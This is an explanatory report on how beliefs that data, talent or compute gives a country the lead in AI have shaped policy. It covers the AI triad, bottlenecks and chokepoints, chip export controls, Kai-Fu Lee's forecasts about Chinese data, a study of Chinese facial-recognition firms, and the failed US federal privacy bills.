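# Data, talent, compute: how beliefs about what gives a country an advantage in AI have shaped policy

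## How a belief about data, talent or compute becomes policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of programming it by hand. Training takes data, methods, skilled people (policy writers usually say "talent") and computing power, or "compute", which covers both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Since about 2017 officials, analysts and companies, above all in the United States and China, have argued over whether data, talent or compute decides who leads. These beliefs overlapped in time, and many people held more than one. People have used them to argue for and against privacy laws, visa rules, export controls on chips and safety regulation for the largest models.

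### How developers train a model

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, summarized the technology in one sentence in a paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and Buchanan offered the division to policymakers as a guide.

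Buchanan's main example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They wrote an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and estimates which word comes next. The training program compares the estimate with the actual word, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps with each new stretch of text. Engineers don't program in the rules of grammar. The steps are all arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, so developers measure a training run by its total FLOP. By Buchanan's account, 88 percent of readers took some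 of GPT-3's text for convincingly human writing.

Data determines what a model can learn, algorithms determine how much it learns from a given amount of data and calculation, and compute limits how many weights the developer can adjust and how many times. Compute also matters after training, because every answer requires calculation, and recent models gain a good deal of their ability by calculating for longer before they answer.

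The triad of data, algorithms and compute leaves out the people who clean the data, design the algorithms, keep thousands of chips running together, and grade or demonstrate answers in the later stages of training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe talent as an input that orchestrates the other three. Their example is the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most leading models today, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Lennart Heim had made the same point in an interview that Welch and Schneider (2023) published as *AI Compute 101*. Asked what goes into better algorithms, he replied that "naively" one could just say talent. This is why political argument tends to group data, talent and compute, with talent in place of algorithms.

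### Bottlenecks, gaps and chokepoints

Someone who calls an input "the key to AI" may mean that it limits progress now, that it sets one country apart from its rival, or that a government can control it. One of these claims can be true of an input when the others are not, and a good deal of confused policy argument comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so that more of the others helps little. A bottleneck does not necessarily give one country an advantage over another. In the same interview, Heim expected high-quality text to be the first kind of data to run short. If laboratories in two countries train models on text from the same public web, that shortage slows both without giving either a lead.

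A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where a government can cut others off. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) define the "chokepoint effect" as the capacity of privileged states to limit or penalize the use of a network's hubs by others. They argue that a state needs a hub that others cannot easily avoid, legal authority over it, and domestic institutions that let the state use that authority. They compare two networks. The United States and its allies could cut whole countries off from the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could make companies at the hubs hand over information, but it lacked a chokepoint, even though American firms were central to the network, because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they shut another state out.

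Dependence alone is not enough either. A discussion published by the Japan Economic Foundation compares coal with dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in dollars. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese firms would buy it elsewhere at a higher price, but a bank that lost access to dollar clearing could no longer operate globally.

Energy could be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* describes electricity as an emerging limit on how fast AI systems can grow, and suggests that China, with its larger energy base and central planning, may be better placed to expand in the long run. The group campaigns on AI policy, so it has a position to argue. If it is right, electricity would be a bottleneck for American developers, but Washington would have no hub it could use to deny electricity to China.

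### A small example with numbers

Suppose that a country's AI output equals the smallest of its three inputs, and that it has 4 units of data, 6 of talent and 10 of compute. Its output is 4. Doubling compute to 20 changes nothing, because data still sets the limit. Raising data to 6 lifts output to 6, but talent then limits output too. Any further gain requires more of both, so an analyst who called data the key input would have been right before the increase but only partly right after it.

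A rival with data 4, talent 6 and compute 5 also produces 4, so the first country's twofold lead in compute gives it no advantage today. If both later raise data and talent to 10, the first produces 10 and the rival 5, and the whole gap is due to compute. Suppose instead that data and talent stay the same and the first country controls the rival's chip supply. Cutting the rival's compute from 5 to 4 doesn't change its output, but cutting it to 3 makes compute the bottleneck and lowers output to 3. A government can therefore gain by restricting an input that was not the rival's bottleneck, but if the restriction is too small it gains nothing, even if customs officers stop every shipment they meant to stop.

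All of this depends on the rule that the smallest input sets output, which assumes that no input can substitute for another. Economists call this a fixed-proportions production function. Two other rules allow substitution. If output is the geometric mean of the three inputs (the cube root of their product), plenty of one input partly makes up for little of another. If output is their plain average, a unit of any input is as good as a unit of any other.

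| How the inputs combine | Data 4, talent 6, compute 10 | Compute doubled to 20 | Data raised to 6 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest input sets output | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Plain average | 6.7 | 10 | 7.3 |

Under the smallest-input rule, the extra compute is wasted. Under the other two, doubling compute helps more than the increase in data, even though data is still the scarcest input. The term "bottleneck" is much less useful in those cases, and a country should mainly ask which input it can add most cheaply.

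There is little evidence on which rule fits AI. Economists distinguish the rules by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly how far buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Zero corresponds to the smallest-input rule, one to the geometric mean, and higher values to inputs that replace each other readily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between compute and staff in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories came to use far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and staff good substitutes.

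Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, not just any calculations. Those models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages even as the price of a calculation fell. When experiments replace raw compute, the estimate drops to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, and the smallest-input rule applies again.

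Neither estimate is very reliable. The authors lacked figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They concede that this assumption could badly distort the near-zero estimate in particular, because it in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. But accounting for model size changed the result a great deal, which should not have happened if the first specification were sound. These data cannot show whether a country short of chips could make up the difference with engineers.

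Better algorithms can also substitute for compute. Heim cited research on image recognition which found that they had contributed about as much to progress as added compute. But there may be a ceiling on this substitution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals algorithm quality times training compute, but algorithm quality stops helping once it exceeds compute. With compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more until the developer buys more compute. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, a shortage might push them toward methods that need less compute, and the ceiling would be a poor guide to what a country under export controls could achieve.

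### What makes an input governable

Whether a government can control an input to AI depends on features that have little to do with how models learn. Sastry and colleagues identify four such features and argue that compute has all of them.

The first feature is that officials can detect compute. Leading AI systems run on tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. These buildings need permits and a grid connection, but they can still escape notice underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one does not reveal which models run there.

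Officials can also deny people access to compute. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and many people can use it at once. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips and look up their operations per second, memory and communication speed. Talent is harder to quantify. Citation counts, for example, favor older researchers and vary by field.

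Last, a few companies dominate supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American company Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Farrell and Newman's argument depends on hubs like these. Concentration can fade, and customers who are cut off have a reason to build their own supply.

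The ratings below are the judgments of Sastry and colleagues, not measurements.

| Property | What it lets a government do | Data | Talent | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Find out who has the input | Low | Medium | High |
| Excludability | Keep the input from someone | Medium | Medium | High |
| Quantifiability | Set and check a limit | Medium | Low | High |
| Concentrated supply | Act through a few companies | Low | Medium | High |

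Talent differs from compute in ways that its middling scores don't show. If a government refuses a researcher a visa, the researcher can take the same skills to a rival's laboratory, but the rival can't use a chip it never receives. Civil liberties also limit what a democracy may do to people, as Sastry and colleagues stress, but they don't protect hardware.

None of the four properties shows whether compute decides who leads. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that it does, partly from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and compute. The two claims are easy to confuse, because an official who can control compute has a motive to believe that it matters. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think this happened in Washington. They say compute became the official shorthand for advanced AI because agencies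 could count and license it, and that officials went from a fair observation, that compute was a practical bottleneck for frontier research, to the belief that compute measures how dangerous a system is. They point to Ukrainian forces, who use small models with millions of parameters on modest hardware. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, writing that specialized military AI that needs little compute probably calls for other policies. It is still disputed how much of the danger that worries governments comes from systems that need large training runs.

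### Three grades of influence

A law can fit a belief without having come from it. Beliefs influence policy at three levels, each of which takes different evidence to establish. At the weakest level, advocates argued the belief to a government, and an article or a transcript is enough to prove it. At the middle level, officials cited the belief to justify a decision, so the evidence is the text of the rule or the speech that announced it. At the strongest level, the government would have done something else, or nothing, without the belief. This is hard to establish because it takes testimony from people involved in the decision, or some feature of the rule that is difficult to explain any other way.

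In the summer of 2020, Ben Buchanan published *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* in Foreign Affairs, where he complained that policy debate focused on data and algorithms and treated compute as "a boring commodity". In 2021 he joined the White House staff with a handful of colleagues who shared his view, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In late 2025 he told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that the group came in with convictions about computing power and spent 2021 and 2022 putting the controls in place.

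On this account, the belief changed the decision. But Buchanan said that when officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips "before even considering really powerful AI systems". He considers that justification entirely true and thinks the controls make sense without any assumption about such systems. So a belief can reach the highest grade even when officials put other reasons first. Buchanan's account calls for some caution, because he is proud of the policy and has an interest in having been right about compute. The design of the rule supports him, though. Sastry and colleagues describe the controls as concentrating on AI chips for data centers and leaving out consumer chips such as those for gaming.

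The CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes domestic chip manufacturing, committed about $50 billion to the industry. Buchanan describes it as a supply-chain policy that a legislator could support without believing in powerful AI. Counting laws about chips can therefore overstate how much policy came from the belief that compute gives a country an advantage in AI.

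## The belief that data decides, and how it fared

The reasoning behind this belief is easiest to follow for a single company. Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and at the Chinese search company Baidu, set it out in *AI Transformation Playbook* (2018), a guide for executives. A search engine records which links people click after each query. Engineers use those records to make the results more accurate, better results attract more users, and those users' clicks provide more data. Ng called this loop the "Virtuous Circle of AI" and thought it would be hard for competitors to break into.

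Applied to countries, the loop implies that companies should have more to learn from, and should pull ahead of foreign rivals, if their country has more people online and they record more of what those people do. This assumes that companies learn mainly from users at home, and that data collected for one purpose is useful for another. Ng was wary of the second assumption even within one company. He had seen chief executives overspend on collecting low-value data, or buy a company for its data and then find that many terabytes of it were useless.

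### What ten times more data buys

In the 2010s most commercial AI used supervised learning, in which the developer supplies examples with the right answers, called labels. A system that spots bad loans learns from past loans marked as repaid or not. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, explained in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018) that internet companies had so many labels because people label an example for free whenever they buy an item or pass it over. Lee also stressed that each system worked in a single domain, so a program that assessed loans could do nothing else. Under those conditions the company with the most customers for a service had the most examples to train on, and it was reasonable to see data as the bottleneck.

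Sun and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of adding data in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained image-recognition networks on an internal Google collection of 300 million images and on random subsets of 10 million, 30 million and 100 million, then tuned each network to find objects in photographs and scored the results. The score kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, even though about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

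On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of accuracy, so going from 10 million images to 100 million helps as much as going from 100 million to a billion. Believers in data could point out that the curve was still rising at 300 million. But a logarithmic curve also limits the value of a lead in data. Suppose that each tenfold increase adds 5 percentage points of accuracy. A company with four times its rival's data is then 3 points ahead, one with ten times is 5 ahead, and one with fifty times is 8.5 ahead. If both companies double their data, the gap stays the same. Ng's loop therefore widens the leader's advantage only if the leader's multiple keeps growing. A few points can still be worth a lot of money, since going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy halves the errors.

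More data also required more compute in this experiment. Sun and colleagues compared the networks after each had passed over its own images four times, so ten times the images meant ten times the calculation. Training on the full collection took two months on 50 Nvidia chips. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of such experiments, reports that small networks could not make full use of the extra images in any of them, and that huge datasets clearly helped when the first training task resembled the final one. Even when the belief looked strongest, more data mainly helped developers who could also afford bigger models.

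### Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts

On September 16, 2018, Lee told a forum in China that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018). His book *AI Superpowers*, published that month, makes the same comparison. In an interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, excerpted by Zeringue (2018), Lee estimated that China had roughly ten times as much data as the United States. It had four times as many people, and each produced perhaps two or three times as much data because they also paid, ordered food and rented bicycles by phone. On the website of Sinovation Ventures, he put the Chinese lead in mobile payment transactions at fifty to one.

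*A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) quotes Lee as putting the United States at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but he discounted that lead because academics publish their results. *Data Sheet—How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) summarizes the rest of his argument. AI had moved from an age of discovery, which favored brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which engineers needed only to be competent and the advantage went to whoever had the most data. Lee also saw China's entrepreneurs and state support as advantages. He invests in Chinese startups, so he had a stake in the forecast.

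He gave several dates. Some come from the speech and the book, one from a talk at New York University described in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, and one from a summary of the book's argument on the blog of the venture firm Bowery Capital.

| Forecast | Reported by | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years | NYU Tandon | About 2020 |
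| China on an equal footing in AI technology in five years | Gao and Wu | 2023 |
| A slight Chinese lead in AI development in five years | Xing | 2023 |
| Robots and self-driving vehicles go from 90–10 in America's favor to 50–50 in five years | Bowery Capital | About 2023 |
| China overtakes the United States as global leader within a decade | Pressman and Chandler | 2028 |

The forecasts don't quite agree with one another, and a "50–50 split" is hard to evaluate without knowing what is being divided. But they share the premise that no big breakthrough was coming soon, so the country best at applying the last one would win. Lee wrote in 2018 that AI would stay narrow for the foreseeable future, that nobody knew how to engineer general capabilities, and that reaching them would take dozens of big breakthroughs, when the field had seen one in 60 years.

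### Five dimensions instead of one

The first careful test of the comparison with oil came the next summer. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), by the analyst Matt Sheehan, compares data to labor instead. A country with many workers may still have a weak economy if the workers lack skills or can't move to where employers need them. Sheehan judged which country led on each of five dimensions of data, and called the results a "relatively subjective" snapshot.

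| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company can learn from | Tied | China has more users at home, American companies more abroad |
| Depth | How many kinds of behavior a company records per user | China | Phones handle meals, bicycle trips and appointments |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a consistent digital form | United States | More reliable records, and much earlier spending on business software |
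| Diversity | Variety of people and languages | United States | A mixed population and users worldwide |
| Access | Whether companies can obtain data from public spaces | China | City governments share camera feeds with private firms |

Lee's tenfold figure is weakest on quantity because it multiplies populations, while companies train on data from their users, wherever those users live. The Chinese messaging service WeChat had 1.1 billion users in 2019, almost all Chinese, and Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. The South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* reported that Sheehan judged quantity a tie. That left Lee's argument about depth, the "two or three times" in his multiplication. Depth helps most with products such as shopping recommendations, which depend on knowing one person's habits.

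Even China's leads were smaller in practice than they appeared. On access, Sheehan noted that many Chinese surveillance cameras had no AI attached, and that cities often could not store the footage or feed it into larger systems. On diversity, he expected a system trained on a billion Chinese faces to struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that the myth of a Chinese data advantage was helping opponents of American privacy legislation.

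### Data for weapons

The claim sounded most alarming when people applied it to armies, because the Chinese government can requisition commercial data for military use and the American government can't do so in the same way. *Messier than Oil*, a CSET report, concluded that this access probably would not help China build AI-enabled weapons faster. Military systems need data from the environment in which they will operate, and commercial data and the models trained on it are hard to transfer to military tasks. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report, gives the example of a self-driving tank. Street footage from millions of ordinary cars shows lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, few of which a tank would meet on a battlefield.

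CSET's analysts also argued that countries should not be compared by their total volume of data. In any one application, the country that first stores the relevant data digitally, cleans it, labels it and prepares it for training has the advantage, and that could be a smaller country or one with less raw data. This argument is about operational systems, but commercial data could be more useful for tasks that are much the same in military and civilian use, such as recognizing faces.

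### Police cameras and commercial software

The best evidence for the belief also comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied what happened to Chinese companies that gained access to police data. A company that builds a face-matching system for a city's police trains it on the city's footage. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. After training such a system, a company can reuse the data or the algorithm in a product for shops that want to track customers.

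The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's new software from the official register and used a neural network to sort it into commercial and government products. To separate the effect of data from that of the money and prestige that come with any government contract, they compared companies that all had a first contract with a public security agency. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then compared how much each group's software output rose after the contract.

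Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones (an increase of 20.2 percent over their level before the contract) and 2.9 more government products (51.9 percent). The government work did not crowd out the commercial work. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products, so the richer data accounts for roughly a quarter of the 7.7-product gain among companies with data-rich contracts. That share understates the contribution of data if the data-scarce contracts also supplied some.

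The companies that won data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded, so the main worry is that they were stronger to begin with. But the method compares each company with its own past, which removes fixed differences between companies, and before the contracts these companies didn't differ from the others in level or trend. The result also held in checks that counted only major releases, used total cameras instead of cameras per person, or controlled for company and contract characteristics. The measure of data is weaker, because the footage each company received was inferred from nearby cameras rather than observed.

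The study supports the claim that data caused Chinese companies to produce more in a field that needs a lot of it. It compares Chinese companies with one another, so it can't show how much of China's position relative to the United States comes from data. The companies got their data from state cameras, through what Sheehan called access, whereas Lee's argument relied mostly on data from hundreds of millions of people using their phones.

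### What language models changed

A language model trains by predicting the next word, so the text itself provides the labels, and a developer doesn't need customers to produce them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on text from the public web, and reached a mass audience only in late 2022, with ChatGPT. This reversed the order of Ng's loop, since the capable model came before the users. Conversations with users help developers improve later versions, but OpenAI got its head start from text that anyone with a web crawler could collect.

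This removed much of the value of the data in which China led. Models learn about writing and reasoning from text, and very little from records of payments, meal deliveries and bicycle trips. Public text in Chinese is scarce. China had 800 million internet users when Lee made his forecasts, but by the usual counts only 1 or 2 percent of websites are in Chinese, while about half are in English. These counts ignore the size of websites, so the Chinese share of text is probably somewhat higher. The share is still low, partly because much of Chinese online life takes place inside apps such as WeChat. These apps gave Chinese companies detailed records of their users, but outside crawlers mostly can't reach what people write there.

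The shortage of Chinese text on the open web limits models that need to know Chinese sources and write good Chinese. It gives neither country much of a lead, because laboratories in both can download the same web. Text inside the apps still has value, and its owners may hold a private reserve of it, which fits the argument some people made in 2026 that the scarce data is now inside firms.

Developers can also make data. In his 2019 analysis, Sheehan pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He warned that if such methods spread, user data would lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent. They did spread to language models in subjects where software can check an answer, such as mathematics and programming. The model produces many attempts, and the developer trains it on the ones that pass. Each attempt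 takes compute, so in these subjects a developer can use compute to make data.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the United States has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". If that is true, some of the most useful training data in China came from American models, nearly the reverse of what Lee's comparison with Saudi Arabia implied.

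### How Lee's forecasts turned out

Lee's argument held up best for facial recognition, one of the fields in which he said China had more data. By 2022 Beraja and colleagues described Chinese companies as leading innovators in the field, and on VoxChina, a site that summarizes economic research, they argued that data from the state had contributed to China's leadership in AI. But they also estimated that police contracts helped companies even in places with few cameras, which is a reason for caution about crediting the data. The Chinese government also subsidized the industry and was a very large customer.

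Lee was partly right about consumer applications. Chinese companies built some of the world's largest apps, and in a November 2026 interview reported in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he named Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance as businesses that skeptics had underestimated. He had expected American companies to win the developed markets and Chinese companies to do better in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but ByteDance's TikTok succeeded in the United States and Europe. TikTok chooses videos by learning from what people watch, which makes it one of the clearest examples of Ng's loop. Its foreign success depended on data from foreign viewers, so China's population can't explain it.

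China also tightened its regulation of internet companies. Evdaimon (2023), in *AI Superpowers*, asked Lee about the book five years after it came out. Lee said he still saw data as the new oil, but that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. Regulators had stopped the largest apps from taking over or killing smaller rivals, and China had passed a privacy law. Evdaimon is a former colleague of Lee's and works for an investor in his funds, so the interview was friendly.

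The two-year forecast for business AI looked weak almost from the start. These systems learn from a company's own records, and Sheehan found that American hospitals, companies and public offices were far ahead in digitizing theirs.

The forecasts for 2023 were wrong about frontier language models, the most capable general systems of their day. The United States led that year and still led three years later. Lee himself told Fortune in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but China Daily is a state newspaper, and a few points on a test can correspond to many months of work. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the benchmarking firm Artificial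 Analysis's list in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models.

Lee's explanation has changed more than his optimism. In the 2026 interview he credited Chinese progress to frugal engineering and market competition, and said the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs. He also thought American companies had good reason to spend more, because money attracts the best researchers and pays for the computing power they need to experiment. In 2018 he had thought that breakthroughs were rare and that elite researchers were becoming less of an advantage. Language models were the kind of breakthrough he had discounted, and they arrived within the five years his forecasts covered.

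Lee's broader expectation has partly held up. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", which resembles the age of implementation he had in mind. However, it attributes this to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy rather than a surplus of data. The forecast that China will overtake the United States within a decade runs until 2028.

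## Data in law: privacy bills, transfer rules and China's data market

The claim that Chinese companies had an edge in data reached Congress five months before Lee's book appeared. On April 10, 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that the wrong rules would let Chinese companies get ahead. Over the next eight years, Americans cited the value of data both to oppose strict privacy law and to justify keeping their data away from China and Chinese companies. Meanwhile, China passed a strict privacy law and built markets for trading data.

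### Zuckerberg's warning and the reply

Zuckerberg's claim was narrower than many later accounts of it. At the U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Orrin Hatch asked which changes in the law would help. Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain simply what they do with data, that users control what they share, and that the law leave room for innovation, for example in face recognition. He accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition but said, without giving evidence, that American companies had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

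Face recognition was a strong example for him to pick, because Beraja and colleagues later found that police data raised the output of Chinese companies in that field. Harvard Magazine, in *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), reported the finding as a possible "inherent and decisive advantage" for authoritarian states. But even if Congress had let Facebook skip asking for consent, the company would have received no police footage, so the finding does little to support the case against consent rules.

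People outside the industry held the same belief. A month after the hearing, the risk-analysis firm RANE argued in *AI Makes Personal Privacy a Matter of National Strategy* (2018) that China did not yet have to worry about privacy because its citizens cared less about it and its legal protections were vague. The World Economic Forum (2019) described Zuckerberg's argument as conventional wisdom.

The main reply came in February 2019 from Sacks and Laskai, who wrote in Slate that Zuckerberg would not be able to use China this way for much longer, because China was starting to build a data protection system to police Facebook's Chinese counterparts. The scholar Jeffrey Ding told Fortune (2019) that Westerners were confusing privacy from the government with privacy from companies. Chinese consumers could do little about privacy from the government but were wary of companies that handled their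 data carelessly. When Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in early 2018 that Chinese people would trade privacy for convenience, he caused an uproar online, and a consumer group in Jiangsu province sued Baidu that year for collecting data without consent. These anecdotes don't measure public opinion. Sacks and Laskai's prediction about regulation came true in 2021.

### How lobbyists used the argument

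In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced how the race with China had grown from an occasional talking point into a standard argument against regulation. A photographer at the 2018 hearings captured Zuckerberg's notes, which included the line that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned Congress that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its technological competition with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. But the Biden administration rejected this reasoning in its July 2021 order on competition, and by then China was using antitrust law against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

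On privacy, AI Now's most recent example was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which opposed the federal privacy bill of 2022. Only one paragraph of the Chamber's statement, by Crenshaw (2022), mentions a "global race with China" in AI. There, Crenshaw objected to the impact assessments that companies would have to run before deploying AI, but didn't claim that they would have too little data. Crenshaw gave far more space to the cost for small businesses, state laws that the bill would leave in place, and lawsuits.

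In July 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce again cited the race with China when it asked senators for a national law that would override state laws and bar private lawsuits. Crenshaw (2025) told a House committee, on the Chamber's behalf, that data underpins American leadership in AI. In June 2026 the Chamber backed the SECURE Data Act, a federal bill that met its conditions (Crenshaw 2026, *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*). The Chamber supported or opposed bills based on how they treated state laws and private lawsuits, and it cited China in both cases.

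AI companies have since used the argument well beyond privacy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on its author's research with colleagues, describes campaigns against state AI laws and a 2025 OpenAI submission that mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request to loosen copyright limits on training data. The copyright request was more directly about data than most of the privacy lobbying was, since copyright can limit what text a developer may train on. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the think tanks in its story.

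### Why the federal privacy bills failed

The United States has privacy laws for particular sectors, such as health care, but no general one. Congress has seriously considered three general bills since 2022. They differ mainly on whether the federal law would override state laws (preemption) and whether individuals could sue companies that break it.

| Bill | Effect on state laws | Can individuals sue? | Furthest point reached |
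|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Overrides most, with exceptions | Yes, with limits | House committee approved it 53–2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Overrides most, including some stronger ones | Yes | House committee canceled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Overrides any state law related to its provisions | No | House subcommittee held a hearing in June |

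The 2022 bill came closest. It would have given people rights over their data and required data minimization, which means collecting only what a service needs. The committee voted 53–2 to advance it that July, according to the National Law Review, more than four years after Zuckerberg's warning. Such a lopsided vote would have been unlikely if fear of China had been decisive.

California then organized against the bill. In August the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), the state's privacy regulator, wrote to House leaders that preemption would significantly weaken Californians' existing protections. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, declined to support the bill in that form. *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022), in the Los Angeles Times, called her statement a potential death knell. *Will California be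 the death of national privacy legislation*, from Brookings, attributed her position to the Californian campaign. The House never voted on the bill. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, also thought its enforcement too weak, so the bill lost support both from people who thought its right to sue was too strong and from people who thought it was too weak.

In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed a compromise for both houses. It would have overridden much state law, including an Illinois statute on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. That June the House committee canceled its vote on the proposal after Republican leaders objected.

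With the 2026 bill, competition with China has become an argument for a national privacy law. In the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, supports such a law because "We're competing with China to innovate." Republicans wrote the bill without Democrats. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports Democrats' main objections, which are that the bill would override stronger state protections and let companies collect what they liked as long as they disclosed the purpose. Some Republicans also had doubts, and one wanted companies to ask people before sharing any of their data.

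By late September 2026 Congress had passed none of the three bills. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes an expert at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who called the chance of a law before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Delay has made agreement harder, because each new state privacy law gives another state something to lose from federal preemption. One state had a general privacy law in force when the committee voted in 2022, five did in April 2024, and 22 had enacted one by June 2026.

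These state laws also suggest that lawmakers did not widely accept that privacy law gives China the lead in AI. If they had, they should have resisted it in the states too, yet governors of both parties signed such laws. The comparison is imperfect, because state legislators probably think less about rivalry with China than members of Congress do. But the states passed their laws without the two main federal disputes, since state legislators never had to settle the question of preemption and most of their laws don't let individuals sue.

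The record therefore supports the weakest grade of influence, that advocates made the argument to the government. The 2026 bill meets the middle grade, because an official, Guthrie, cited competition with China to justify its lenient design, although he spoke of innovation in general and didn't say that data decides the contest. There is no good evidence for the strongest grade. Disputes over preemption and the right to sue are enough to explain why the 2022 and 2024 bills failed, though it is hard to rule out that the argument weakened drafts before they became public.

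### Personal data as a security asset

National-security officials had a different concern, that a Chinese company or agency might use records about Americans to find spies, blackmail officials or track soldiers. A file on one well-placed person can be enough for that, whereas training a model takes a great many examples. Officials sometimes cited both concerns, and the design of the rules helps show which one mattered more.

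The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that can block foreign purchases of American companies, began treating personal data as a security matter in the late 2010s. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell. A 2018 law and its 2020 rules let the committee review even minority stakes in companies that hold sensitive data on more than a million people. The rules also cover smaller collections if the company tailors its products to military or intelligence staff. This makes sense for preventing espionage but has little to do with training AI.

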